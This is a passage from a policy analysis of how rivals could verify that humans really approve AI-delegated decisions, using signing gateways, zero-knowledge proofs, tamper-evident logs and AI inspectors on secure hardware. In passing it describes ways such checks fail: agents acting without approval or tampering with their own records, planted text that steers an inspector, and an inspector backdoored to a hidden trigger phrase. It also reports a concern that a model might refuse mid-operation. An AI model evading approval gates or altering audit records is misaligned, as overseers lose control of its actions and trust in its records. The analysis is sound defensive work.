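States have not yet agreed to negotiate a treaty on conventional weapons that could include a scheme like the glass box. They discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. A review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The agreement did not commit the parties to binding rules. Around 100 countries wanted such rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*.

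A binding treaty is still possible. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that government experts will draft the instrument and recommend its legal status. But any one party can block the result, so some observers want states to prepare for talks outside the convention. Those talks would be easier to conclude but might not include the countries with the most advanced weapons.

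The drafts so far would be of little help to a verifier. The working description in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) covers a system that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. This is a capability, which inspectors cannot rule out, while the glass box scheme would test how an army used a weapon in a particular attack. A remotely controlled drone with an unused autonomous setting could fit the description even if every record showed a human command.

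The experts' final report, adopted in September 2026, affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment. But Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes, the final version dropped references to traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a weapon came to attack. A later treaty could still require records, but its supporters would have to overcome similar objections.

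The parties also disagree about what control means. According to a United Nations transcript of the September talks, Turkey's delegation said that the text should not be read as requiring constant direct human control of a weapon. It referred to autonomous functions within limits that a human has authorised beforehand. Read broadly, that position could let one command in the morning cover every attack a drone made that day. The glass box scheme would record one human decision followed by many shots, and whether that was a violation would depend on the treaty's wording.

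States could try the scheme without waiting for a treaty. Altmann suggests a voluntary version in which a trusted intermediary holds the hashes and confirms on request that a recording is authentic. The United States and China could test this on a few types of drone under their Shenzhen understanding, and learn how often genuine records fail to match their hashes.

### Limits set by AI suppliers

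A company that supplies AI to an army can also restrict its use by contract. The American developer Anthropic tried to do this in its negotiations with the Pentagon. By its own account, it asked that its Claude models not be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that it objected to autonomous weapons because it thought current models were not reliable enough and would endanger soldiers and civilians.

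In response, Trump told federal agencies on 27 February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would have the company designated a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic challenged two designations, which were made under two separate laws. In August, a California court ruled for the company on one of them and found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against it for speaking publicly. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked that court to reconsider, and its challenge was still open in mid-November.

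Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the Pentagon feared deaths if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation, and that the appeals court found this concern reasonable. An army could raise the same objection to any plan to enforce limits through the model itself, including Scher and Thiergart's idea of models that refuse to help violate international agreements.

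Limits set by suppliers would give a rival little assurance. B cannot read A's contracts, and A can change suppliers. By May 2026, the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from eight other technology companies on its classified systems. A supplier may also be unable to see how an army uses its model on a classified network. Anthropic's exception concerned *fully* autonomous weapons, so it would not clearly have covered software that recommended targets if an officer approved each one.

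## Proving human approval without revealing the decision

The glass box scheme protects an army's secrets only for a while, because the army must eventually hand over the full record of each sampled attack. A bank's customers or a ministry's informants may need protection for much longer. Harack and colleagues note that a verification method might avoid the trade-off between transparency and security if it could demonstrate compliance without revealing anything else. A could attempt this by having its officers sign every decision with a personal key, then proving to B that the signatures exist without showing who signed or what they signed.

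### How officers would sign decisions

Suppose A is the bank that has promised that an officer will make every decision to close an account. The procedure might work as follows.

1. An enrolment office checks each officer's identity in person and issues a hardware key, a small device that creates a secret signing key and never releases it. The office signs the matching public key, which anyone can use to check the officer's signatures but not to make them.
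2. When the AI system recommends closing an account, it sends the command to a gateway, a separate computer that it cannot alter. The gateway stores the exact command and computes a hash of the command and the decision file.
3. The gateway shows the officer the command and the file on a screen that the AI system cannot change.
4. To approve, the officer touches the hardware key or gives a fingerprint, and the device signs the hash.
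5. The gateway checks the signature and carries out the stored command. Without a valid signature, it does nothing.
6. The gateway adds the hash and the signature to an append-only log, which accepts new entries but does not allow anyone to change old ones unnoticed.

Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, built a gateway much like this one, but with the signing key on the user's phone instead of a separate device. They argue that an approval adds security only if someone who has taken over the AI agent cannot produce it, and only if it specifies exactly what the person is approving. If the screen showed only "close dormant account", a faulty agent could obtain the officer's approval and then close an account other than the one the officer meant.

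The gateway must also be the only system with the login for closing accounts. *Guarded Commits* (2026) points out that if an AI agent holds the login itself while a human reviews its work somewhere else, the action can go ahead without the human. Each approval should work only once, or A's software could reuse an old signature. *Provable Authority* (2026) handles this with a single-use credential, which its system issues only after checking the action against limits on each transaction and on the total.

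The system that records the approval also matters. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an invented case where a firm claims that a person approves every external email. For one email, the only evidence of approval is a click on "confirm", recorded by the AI agent's own chat window. The firm's policy requires a permission from a separate server, and that server's complete log contains none for this email. That one email disproves the firm's claim, even though the user may well have meant to send it.

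A can build the log as a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of the entries in pairs and repeats this with the results until a single hash, the root, remains. Changing any entry changes the root. To show that a particular closure is among 10,000 entries, A needs to supply only about 14 intermediate hashes, which take up less than half a kilobyte. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work in which a log of 80 million events needed only 3 KB of proof.

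If nobody else had the root, A could rewrite the whole log and compute a new root. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) warns that an append-only log does not by itself remove the need to trust the operator who controls it. A should therefore send B the root every hour, much as an army would deposit hashes with a treaty body. B would then notice if A added or removed an approval for an earlier hour.

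### The rule as a formal statement

If B asked for the signatures and checked them, it would learn how many officers A has, when each one works and which decisions they handled, even if the decision files stayed secret. A zero-knowledge proof can hide all of this.

*Lattice-Based Dynamic k-Times Anonymous Authentication with Attribute-Based Credentials* (2025) formally defines two properties of such a proof. A prover who can convince the verifier must know the hidden values, apart from a very small chance of error, and the verifier learns nothing except that the prover knows them. Cryptographers show the second property by writing a program that can produce a transcript that looks like a real proof without being given the hidden values.

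For A's decisions, the public values are:

- the hashes *c*₁, …, *c*ₙ of the *n* decisions in the log;
- the hour *h*ᵢ and day *d*ᵢ in which A committed to each hash;
- the enrolment office's public key *E*.

For each decision *i*, A keeps secret the officer's public key *p*ᵢ, the office's signature *e*ᵢ on that key, and the officer's signature *s*ᵢ on the decision. A then proves that it knows secret values that satisfy four conditions:

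- Verify(*E*, *p*ᵢ, *e*ᵢ) = 1 for every *i*, so the office enrolled every key;
- Verify(*p*ᵢ, *c*ᵢ, *s*ᵢ) = 1 for every *i*, so an enrolled key signed every decision;
- #{*i* : *p*ᵢ = *p*, *h*ᵢ = *h*} ≤ 6 for every key *p* and hour *h*;
- #{*i* : *p*ᵢ = *p*, *d*ᵢ = *d*} ≤ 40 for every key *p* and day *d*.

The first two conditions resemble a proof in *Balancing Compliance and Privacy in Offline CBDC Transactions* (2025), which presents a design for a central bank digital currency. In that design, a payer proves that they hold a valid credential and that its key signed the transaction.

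The daily limit is needed because a key can be used day and night. The hourly limit of six decisions allows ten minutes for each, but under that limit alone one key could sign 4,320 decisions in a 30-day month, so three keys would be enough for all 10,000. With a limit of 40 a day, one key can sign at most 1,200 a month, so A needs at least nine keys. That is close to the ten or eleven full-time officers that careful review would take.

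A could also enforce the limits without counting every approval in one large proof. Each approval would carry a tag computed from the officer's secret, the hour and a number from one to six. The tags would look random to B, but the officer's seventh approval in an hour would have to repeat a tag. The Internet Engineering Task Force's draft *ARC Cryptography* (2026) describes credentials with a usage limit. Only someone with the issuer's secret key can check these credentials, so B could not check them if A kept the key to itself.

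*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) proves more generally that short zero-knowledge proofs are possible for computations that consult an outside source, called an oracle, whenever the oracle signs its answers. If we treat A's officers as the oracle, B can confirm, without contacting them, that they approved each decision. To prove a false claim about their answers, A would have to forge a signature.

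The statement still reveals how many decisions A makes each hour, which could be useful to an enemy. A could add blank entries so that every hour shows the same total, but the proof would then also have to establish how many entries were real.

### What proving 10,000 decisions would cost

The proofs would take little time to compute. *libZK* (Frigo, shelat and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Mac with an M4 chip took 16.7 milliseconds to prove possession of one signature made with ECDSA, a widely used method, and 26.5 milliseconds for two. A's statement needs two signatures for each decision, one from the enrolment office and one from the officer, so proofs for 10,000 decisions would take about four and a half minutes. B could check them in less than three minutes.

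These figures are a lower bound because the benchmark hides the signature but not the public key that checks it, and does not count how often each key signed. Support for ECDSA is still useful. According to ISRG, a non-profit that works on internet security, bodies such as the American standards agency NIST have not approved the signature methods best suited to zero-knowledge proofs, and replacing existing identity documents would take years.

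A large quantum computer could eventually forge ECDSA signatures, so A might prefer the newer ML-DSA. Proving an ML-DSA signature took 858 milliseconds, about 50 times as long as proving an ECDSA signature.

A general-purpose prover is slower but more flexible. It runs an ordinary program and proves that the program ran correctly, so A could add rules such as "no approvals from officers on leave" without new cryptography. In *Prezta*, Wei, Borisov and colleagues (2026) used one to prove that a user had permission to operate industrial equipment. Most proofs took about 28 seconds on a desktop computer, down from about 20 minutes before they optimised the program. They think a faster signature check could reduce this to about seven seconds. Their design does not rely on keeping the inputs secret, and a version that did might need more computation.

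| What A proves | Time for one proof | Time for 10,000, one after another |
|---|---|---|
| One ECDSA signature | 16.7 ms | 2.8 minutes |
| Two ECDSA signatures | 26.5 ms | 4.4 minutes |
| One ML-DSA signature | 858 ms | 2.4 hours |
| A full set of access rules, with the faster signature check | 7 s (estimate) | 19 hours |
| A full set of access rules, as tested | 28 s | 3.2 days |

Even the slowest method would keep one desktop computer busy for only about a tenth of the month. The delay matters more if the gateway has to check a proof before each action, as *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes for AI agents. Waiting 28 seconds is acceptable when a bank is closing an account but not when a ship is under missile attack.

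### Personhood credentials, delegation and payments

Several existing proposals contain parts of this scheme, although their designers had other purposes in mind.

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way for internet users to show that they are people and not AI systems, without revealing who they are. An issuer gives each person at most one credential, perhaps after meeting them or checking a physical document. The holder appears under a different pseudonym on each website, and the websites and the issuer cannot link the pseudonyms even if they work together. A website can limit how much each credential holder does.

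Limiting each person to one credential would help B, because nine keys might otherwise belong to fewer than nine people. But the system depends on an honest issuer. *Personhood Credentials* (2025), a follow-up study, describes the user, the issuer and the service provider as separate parties. If A is a government, it may both employ the users and control the issuer, which would let it create credentials for people who do not exist. A and B would need an issuer they both trusted, or B's inspectors would have to watch the enrolment. Officers would also need a second credential showing that they were authorised and trained, since other bank staff could hold personhood credentials too.

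Authenticated delegation addresses a different problem. An online shop or bank may not know whether it is dealing with a customer or the customer's AI agent. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes letting outsiders verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, which human it represents and what that human has permitted. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends access tokens that name both the human and the agent, because agents now often impersonate their users. *HDP* (2026) links each action to the original human authorisation through a chain of signed steps.

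In *HDP*, the human signs the permitted scope before any agent acts. If an officer signed a general plan to clear dormant accounts, the chain would prove that the officer properly authorised the agent that chose which accounts to close and closed them. Under a rule that a human must make each decision, the same chain would be evidence of a violation.

Signed payment mandates can record a person's approval of a specific purchase or of limits within which an AI agent may buy. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a system that Google developed for purchases by AI agents, uses one mandate for what the agent may buy and another for how it may pay. A hash ties both to the merchant's exact offer. The user sees and signs the final purchase if present, but otherwise signs limits in advance and the agent later signs the purchase. An agreement restricting delegation could copy the first method but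 would have to reject the second. It could also copy AP2's rule that no language model may run the screen on which the user consents.

The payments industry is already working on a shared standard. Google and Mastercard have contributed AP2 and a related system called Verifiable Intent to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, according to Kaushik, its chief technology officer. Verifiable Intent is meant to give banks and merchants portable evidence of what a user approved, which they could use in a dispute over a purchase.

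### What a valid signature leaves open

In *PCM* (2026), a protocol for messages between AI agents, a proven approval means that, with negligible exceptions, a particular person answered "approve" to a request about a particular action, and that the approver was neither an AI agent nor the requester. This assumes that the answer came from the person named on the account.

A signature can establish little more than this. The officer might have signed without reading the file, copied the AI's recommendation, or obeyed a manager's order to sign. According to Zhao, no record in the scheme can settle what the approver understood. The formal statement above limits the volume of approvals, which would catch batch signing on the scale reported at Cigna, but a doctor who signed 40 unread files a day would still pass.

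A minimum review time would make nominal review less attractive. The gateway could log when an officer opened each file, refuse a signature for the next ten minutes, and let the officer have only one file open at a time. A could then prove in zero knowledge that every review lasted at least ten minutes. B would need a new root every minute or so, instead of every hour, to stop A from backdating the openings.

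An officer could spend the ten minutes on the phone instead of reading the files. But A would have to pay for the full review time either way, so telling officers to skip the reading would save no labour. A could still save money by hiring cheaper people to wait. The rule would also be hard to accept for urgent military decisions, and exempting them would give A an incentive to call more decisions urgent.

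Two-person approval would be easy to add to the proof. A would show that two different enrolled keys had signed each hash, and the gateway could hide the first officer's answer until the second had signed. Requiring a second officer doubles the labour. It makes misuse of one key less serious and may catch one officer's careless mistake, but it adds little if both officers trust the AI.

Mixing in test cases with deliberate errors would provide better evidence of judgment, but officers would have to sign their refusals as well as their approvals. If A sent B a hash of the list of test cases beforehand, it could later prove that officers had refused at least half of them and no more than 2 per cent of the other cases, without revealing any case or name. B would still have to trust that no officer had seen the list. If the parties could adopt only one of these remedies, they should choose the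 test cases, because officers could take extra time and add extra signatures without thinking about the decision.

### Lent keys

An officer might leave a hardware key plugged in, lend it to an assistant or let a program use it. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) treats a person who wants to hand approval to an AI agent as a possible adversary. It proves that a computer under the agent's control cannot provide secure human approval by itself. Secure approval requires a separate trusted device that can attest that it created the signing key. Without that attestation, the officer could make the key on a laptop and give the software a copy.

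Breckenridge and colleagues assume that an agent cannot physically press a button. They accept that a determined person could build a machine to press it, but consider having to build one a significant barrier. That may be true for an individual user, but an army or a bank that wanted to cheat could easily fit a small motor to each of nine hardware keys.

A biometric check would make this harder. *BioBind* (2026) ties a zero-knowledge login to a biometric capture on a registered device, so having the device is not enough to log in. Its more private version has no counter on each device, so it does not prove a limit on the number of attempts. A biometric check also cannot stop A from paying someone to press a finger to a sensor 40 times a day. B's inspectors could visit occasionally to check whether the enrolled people are at their desks, but this would expose some of the information that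 the proof was meant to hide.

### Actions that bypass the gateway

Cryptography does not solve the completeness problem, because A's proof covers only the decisions in its log. *Mandato* (2026), a system for signed instructions to AI agents, claims that an auditor can verify its log's completeness without trusting the operator. The auditor can detect the removal of a logged entry, but a closure that never reached the system would leave no gap in the log.

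Zhao proves a general version of this. If an unapproved action could occur without changing any independent record, then no sound check can establish that every action was approved. Signatures and hash chains on the operator's own log do not help. Zhao also cites an experiment in which researchers tampered with an AI agent's records 28 times by omitting or inventing events. A hash chain kept by the agent's own software detected none of the changes, while a log outside that software detected all 28.

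A should route every closure through the gateway and remove the other logins. B could then compare the number of entries in the proof with the deposit insurer's count of closures. If emergency logins have to remain, the parties could agree on how often A may use them and require a signed explanation each time.

Zhao allows a mail gateway run by another team in the same firm to count as independent. That may be reasonable for a firm's own auditor, but a rival could not rely on it, because A's leaders can give orders to both teams. B would want to inspect the gateway's software and confirm that A was still running the same version. Confidential computing is one way to do this, although B would then have to trust the hardware as well.

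A single signature can also cover too many decisions. Zhao accepts approval of a batch if it lists the recipient and each document, and warns that asking for every approval separately may encourage automation bias. But if one touch of a key approved 300 closures, A could meet a limit of 40 signatures a day while the AI made almost all the decisions. The limits should therefore apply to decisions, not signatures, and the parties should cap the size of a batch.

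### When the log becomes a tool for watching staff

The gateway would record when each officer opened a file, how long they took and what they chose. A manager could use these records to rank officers by speed, as in Cigna's monthly scorecards, which could weaken the human control the system was built to prove.

The zero-knowledge proof hides the officers' identities from B but not from their employer, A, which holds the log. A could reduce this privacy risk by storing less. *Mandato* replaces sensitive details with hashes, so an organisation can disclose a particular detail later without filling the log with personal data. Fingerprints can stay on the officers' devices, which only need to report a match.

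A could go further and use anonymous credentials inside the bank, so that the gateway confirms that an enrolled officer signed but not which one. Managers could then not rank officers, but they also could not retrain a careless one or investigate a bribe. As a compromise, A could encrypt each officer's identity and split the key between a staff representative and an outside auditor, who would both have to agree before anyone could read a name. The agreement could also forbid managers to use the log when setting pay or promotions, but B would find it hard to check whether they obeyed.

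## Using AI inspectors on a rival's confidential records

A zero-knowledge proof works on rules that a computer can check exactly, such as whether every account closure carries a signature. The best evidence of nominal review may not fit such rules. It could be an email in which a manager tells officers to stop opening files, or a month of chat messages in which nobody mentions a customer's circumstances. B would have to read A's messages to find this evidence, and A would not want B's staff to read them.

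An AI inspector might read A's internal messages, logs and decision files instead. A and B would choose an AI model that both had examined and run it on protected hardware. The model would return a very short answer to an agreed question, perhaps only "yes" or "no", and the hardware would then erase everything the model had read.

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes using AI models as neutral third parties. In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a business stores its customers' data unsafely, while the business wants to keep its code secret. The two agree on a model and an exact prompt, and the model reads the code and the database. The system blocks any output except "YES" or "NO".

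### An inspector that forgets

Human inspectors could read the same records, but no one can wipe their memories afterwards. Harack and colleagues describe a trade-off in which B would trust a human assessor more than a fully automated check, but A would worry that the assessor might remember or pass on secrets. Microsoft and Huawei already let governments examine their source code in tightly controlled rooms, but an army would probably guard its target files more closely than a company guards its code.

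*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) uses game theory to study what changes when a player can commit to forgetting. It imagines two countries close to war that each send a general to inspect the other's weapons. If the generals could forget what they saw, the countries could compare their strength and settle the dispute without either keeping knowledge of the other's tactics for a later attack. People cannot choose to forget, but an AI system could if its hardware enforced the deletion. The rival would also need to be able to confirm that the deletion happened and that no hidden copy remained.

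AI inspectors can also read far more than human inspectors. If A's 10,000 monthly decisions each produce about 100 messages, log entries and files, B has about a million records to check every month. At one minute per record, one person would need nearly nine years. A team of about 100 people could finish in a month, but A would then have to worry about what 100 people remember from its confidential records.

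Forgetting puts B at a disadvantage, because an inspector that starts afresh each month cannot detect that A gave the same excuse in March and June. But A would still have the old records, so the parties could agree that each inspection covers the whole past year.

### Agreeing on the question and the model

The parties first agree on the question, the model, the prompt, the format of the records and the permitted answers. A question such as "Did officers open the original evidence before approving at least 90 per cent of decisions?" gives the model something definite to look for, whereas "Did A comply?" would be too vague. Even so, Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that no one can prove mathematically that a model has answered the intended question, because ordinary language is imprecise.

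Both sides can read the inspection code before it runs. Confidential computing also lets each side keep some material hidden, such as B's test cases, while proving that no one has swapped it. Harack and colleagues recommend that the parties build the inspection system openly but keep some test content secret, since a party that knows the tests can prepare for them.

Both sides can fully check the system only if they can see the model's contents, which in practice means using an open model. But A could then run its own copy privately and learn which records pass. To make this harder, B could collect hashes of A's records as A creates them, and the parties could wait until afterwards to draw the month's model by lot from an agreed list. A would then have to prepare its records for every model on the list and could not change them after the draw.

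### Running the inspection

A encrypts its records so that only the inspecting machine can open them. Software on that machine first checks the records against the hashes B already holds and checks the number of decisions against outside ledgers. If either check fails, the inspection stops.

Before A releases anything, it needs an attestation that the machine is running the agreed code. The chip uses a secret key installed during manufacture to sign a hash of the software it has loaded, and A compares this with the hash of the agreed software. The main processor makers already sell hardware that can do this, and NVIDIA has built it into its AI chips since the Hopper generation. Work cited by Schlegel and Sun found that the protection slowed Hopper chips by no more than 7 per cent.

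An ordinary program should make this check, because AI models do it poorly. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) had ten models act for an inventor trying to sell an idea, and scored from 0 to 1 how much of the idea each model revealed. They simulated the hardware and its checks.

| What the model learned about its surroundings | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It was not on secure hardware | 0.30 |
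| It was on secure hardware, with no proof | 0.45 |
| It was on secure hardware, and a check confirmed this | 0.47 |
| It was supposedly on secure hardware, but the check failed | 0.09 |

The models revealed more after receiving an unproven claim, and proving the claim increased disclosure very little on average. Seven models revealed more after the successful check and three revealed less. If A let an AI agent decide when to hand over A's records, the agent might release them because of a false claim or withhold them from a safe machine.

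The inspection would need little computing. At 500 tokens per record, a million records contain 500 million tokens. Ten chips, each processing 1,000 tokens a second, could get through them in about 14 hours. The machine then signs a statement containing the answer and the hashes of the code and records. It should release the statement at a fixed time, since how long the inspection takes might reveal something about the records.

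It should also release an answer every time, even when it finds no problem. In the regulator example, the system notifies the two sides only when it finds a problem. Between rivals, silence could mean either that A complied or that the machine crashed.

After the inspection, the machine erases its memory. In January 2025, Shumailov and colleagues wrote that NVIDIA's H100 and H200 chips had no built-in way to guarantee erasure, so operators had to resort to measures such as cutting the power. Both sides would want to watch the operators do this.

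### When the sides dispute the answer

A still has the original records, so the parties can repeat the inspection. The same model with the same settings should give the same answer. If A still objects, they could run a second model, and then turn to people.

Harack and colleagues describe how human assessors could take part without revealing much. The assessors would work inside the secure site and see only the material that A had agreed to show them. For each judgment they would send out one bit, which is enough to signal "compliant" or "not compliant". The signal could be as simple as a flag that both sides can see from outside the building.

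The assessors would still remember what they had read, so they might have to agree not to work for any government or leading AI company for several years. In an extreme case, they might have to live in an isolated place for years. Harack and colleagues think this would usually be unworkable, but that a few people might accept it to save an important agreement. Assessors could see the most sensitive records early in their service and spend the rest of it on less sensitive ones, which would make the restrictions less wasteful.

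A could block this step by refusing to show the assessors anything. The agreement should therefore set a deadline for A to accept some form of human review and treat a missed deadline as a violation.

### A data centre on neutral ground

A would not send its records to a machine in B's capital, and B would not trust an answer from a machine in A's. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre in a country that is not closely aligned with either side. A and B would both inspect the equipment before use and monitor it afterwards, and nothing could enter or leave unless both agreed. Each might keep the right to wipe the memory if it feared an attack on the building. With several such centres in different countries, no host could threaten to close the only one.

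The paper suggests that construction could begin immediately, but also says that no publicly known methods solve the main security problems. One problem is how to monitor the site if it has no connection to the outside world. The monitoring equipment has to send its data somewhere, and any link that carries data out could also carry secrets.

Checks on delegation are easier than most uses of such a centre because they need less equipment. Harack and colleagues also consider using neutral centres to develop and run AI models, which could take thousands of chips. Ten or 20 chips for reading text would fit in one room, and inspectors from both sides could examine every cable. Baker and colleagues say engineers still have to build small computing clusters that rivals can secure together.

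### Twenty violations in a million records

Suppose 20 of A's million records reveal a violation, such as a manager's instruction to approve everything. The inspector detects 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the innocent records. It flags

20 × 0.90 = 18 violations, and

999,980 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 innocent records.

The inspector is right about 99.9 per cent of the records, yet only one in 57 of the records it flags is a real violation. Violations are so rare that even a tiny error rate among the innocent records produces far more false flags than true ones. Lowering the false-alarm rate helps a great deal.

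| Innocent records wrongly flagged | False flags | True flags | Share of flags that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 18 | 2% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 18 | 15% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 18 | 64% |
| 0.0001% | 1 | 18 | 95% |

B cannot simply count the flags either. If A complied perfectly, the inspector would still flag about 1,000 records a month. That total would typically vary by about 30 in either direction by chance, so an extra 18 flags would not stand out.

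A second AI inspector could re-read the flagged records. If it had the same error rates as the first but made independent mistakes, it would flag 16 of the 18 violations and only one of the 1,000 innocent records. But two models trained on similar text would probably misclassify the same odd messages. If the second model repeated half of the first one's false alarms, about 500 innocent records would remain flagged.

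Human assessors spending ten minutes on each of the 1,018 flagged records could check them all in about 170 hours, roughly a month's work for one person. That is feasible, and it exposes only a thousandth of A's records to a human reader. The assessors would also make mistakes. If they wrongly confirmed 1 per cent of the innocent records, they would make ten false accusations alongside at most 18 genuine ones.

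### What one answer should summarise

If asked whether any record reveals a violation, the inspector above would answer "yes" every month, even if A complied perfectly. To keep the chance of a false "yes" below 5 per cent, it would have to flag no more than about one innocent record in 20 million.

The parties could instead check whether the number of flags exceeds some limit. To set the limit, they would have to know how often the inspector raises false alarms. Suppose they tested the inspector on 10,000 records known to be innocent, and it flagged ten. The best estimate of the false-alarm rate would be 0.1 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.05 to 0.18 per cent. At the upper end, a compliant party would get about 1,800 flags a month. A limit of 2,000 would protect it from false accusation, but if the true rate were 0.1 per cent, A could usually hide 1,000 violations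 without exceeding the limit.

AI inspectors are better suited to questions about normal practice. For example, the parties could have an inspector check the records of 1,000 randomly chosen decisions for signs that the officer examined the evidence. Suppose the inspector is wrong 10 per cent of the time, whether or not the officer examined the evidence. If officers examined it in 95 per cent of cases, the inspector would report about 86 per cent; if they did so in only 20 per cent, it would report about 26 per cent. A pass mark of 60 per cent would separate the two almost perfectly, even though this inspector makes 100 times as many mistakes about innocent cases as the one that looked for rare violations.

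| Question | What the answer would be worth |
|---|---|
| Does any record reveal a violation? | Nothing, because the answer is always "yes" |
| Are there more than 2,000 flags? | It catches widespread violations but misses 20, or even 1,000 |
| Did officers examine the evidence in most of the sampled decisions? | It separates real review from a habit of nominal review but misses rare violations |
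| Did human assessors confirm a serious violation among the flags? | It can catch a few violations, but people have to read about 1,000 records |

The third question suits most delegation agreements best, because a party can save labour through nominal review only by using it often. The fourth would be worth the burden where a few delegated decisions could do great damage.

Even yes-or-no answers reveal secrets if B can ask enough questions. Ten well-chosen questions are enough to find which of 1,024 map squares contains a base, and 20 can single out one possibility in a million. The agreement should therefore fix the questions in advance and limit how many B may ask each year.

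### Doctored and missing records

An AI inspector can read only what A provides, and the hashes would not expose a record that was false from the start. Managers who expect an inspection may also give their instructions in person.

False records are harder to maintain when the inspector reads everything together. If an email mentions 40 closures on a Friday night and the decision log contains none, the inspector could notice. A party that doctored its logs would also have to keep its emails, rosters and customer complaints consistent with them. Cross-checking works best in large organisations, where many people write about the same events. A small team that agreed to write nothing down would leave little for the inspector to compare, so B would also need evidence from people.

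A might also plant text in its records to influence the model. The parties could treat any such attempt as a violation, and human assessors could check a random sample of the records for it.

### Who checks the inspector

Each side would suspect a model the other had built. A's model might overlook A's violations, while B's might exaggerate them or use its answer to leak one of A's secrets. Harack and colleagues warn that an AI developer could hide a model's abilities behind a password to pass outside tests. An inspector could have a similar hidden flaw and behave normally until a particular phrase appeared in the records. Testers who did not know the phrase would be very unlikely to find it by trying random examples.

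B's tests could be a threat as well. Harack and colleagues give the example of a verifier that tests whether a rival's military AI recognises a particular camouflage pattern. The result could expose a weakness even if the test looked like an ordinary part of the inspection. A would therefore want to test B's tests, and B might then want to test A's tools for doing so. The authors leave this "who watches the watchers" problem unsolved, but suggest several ways to limit it:

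- experts from neutral countries could see more of the private code than either rival would show the other;
- several parties could build separate tools and compare their results;
- the parties could replace part of a private test with an open-source version and see whether its results change sharply;
- each side could declare what a test is for and lock in its contents, then face checks it had not seen before.

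Each surprise check works only once, since the other side can prepare for it next time.

A and B could also each supply one inspector. If a finding of violation needed both to agree, A's inspector could block every accusation. If either one were enough, B's inspector could accuse A whenever B liked. Disagreements should therefore go to human assessors, which protects each side from a biased model supplied by the other, but not from a mistake that both models make.

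### Attacks on the hardware

All of this depends on chips that keep data confidential, and researchers regularly find flaws in them. Harack and colleagues note that NVIDIA did not design the protection on its Hopper chips to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. They also warn that a capable state with unrestricted access to a machine can undermine any protection built into it. Without opening the chip, an attacker might learn something about a record from the chip's power use or from how long the chip takes to process it.

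The building therefore matters as much as the chip. Guards, cameras and inspectors from both sides would make it hard for either to tamper with the machine unnoticed. They could also follow the chips from the factory to the site. Waiting some months before each inspection would help too, as in the glass box scheme.

Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI Agreements*, calculate how valuable a secret such hardware can protect. In their proposal, AI agents for an inventor and an investor negotiate on secure hardware, which deletes the session if they reach no deal. To guard against a dishonest hardware provider, they split the secret so that *k* providers would have to cooperate to steal it. Each provider's breach has a probability *p* of being detected, so the chance that all of them go unnoticed is *q* = (1 − *p*)ᵏ. A colluding provider expects to gain *qV*/*k* from a secret worth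 *V*, and to lose (1 − *q*)*C* if a detected breach costs it *C*. Stealing does not pay as long as

*V* ≤ *kC*(1 − *q*)/*q*.

If *p* is one half, one provider can safely protect a secret worth up to *C*, while three together can protect one worth up to 21*C*. With a penalty of $1 billion per provider, the limit rises from $1 billion to $21 billion.

The calculation applies better to companies than to armies. A state that wanted its rival's war plans could pay a provider's fine or order a provider on its own territory to help. Few firms make advanced AI chips, so it would be hard to find three that no single state can influence. Splitting the records also protects them better in storage than during the inspection, when the model has to read them whole.

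Two banks might accept the hardware already on sale, since neither is likely to attack a chip in a laboratory and either could sue if the other did. Firms, or a regulator and a firm, are therefore the natural first users. Rival armies would take a much larger risk and should probably start with records whose exposure they could tolerate, such as those from training exercises.

### Reading long document sets

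A million records are too many for a model to consider at once. It would have to read them in batches, note what seemed important and compare the notes. This can lose evidence that is spread across batches. Suppose a violation becomes clear only from three messages in different batches, and the model notes each one 90 per cent of the time. It would note all three only 73 per cent of the time.

Test results for AI models go out of date quickly. Shumailov and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model that newer ones have long overtaken, was right only 35 per cent of the time when checking solutions to a mathematical colouring puzzle. That result is weak evidence of how well a model of late 2026 would read office email. Another finding may stay relevant for longer: the model wrote correct code for checking solutions more often than it checked them correctly itself. Ordinary programs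 should likewise count decisions and measure how long files were open, while the model interprets messages.

The parties would have to measure the AI inspector's accuracy on records like A's. They could mix invented violations into real records inside the secure site and count how many the inspector finds, much as seeded-error tests do with human reviewers. They should repeat the test whenever they change the model or the prompt.

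### An AI's judgment on limits to AI

Trusting an AI inspector's judgment can be consistent with limiting AI authority, partly because the inspector has much less power than the systems it checks. It answers one fixed question and cannot fire a weapon or close an account. The parties can also repeat its work and test it with known cases.

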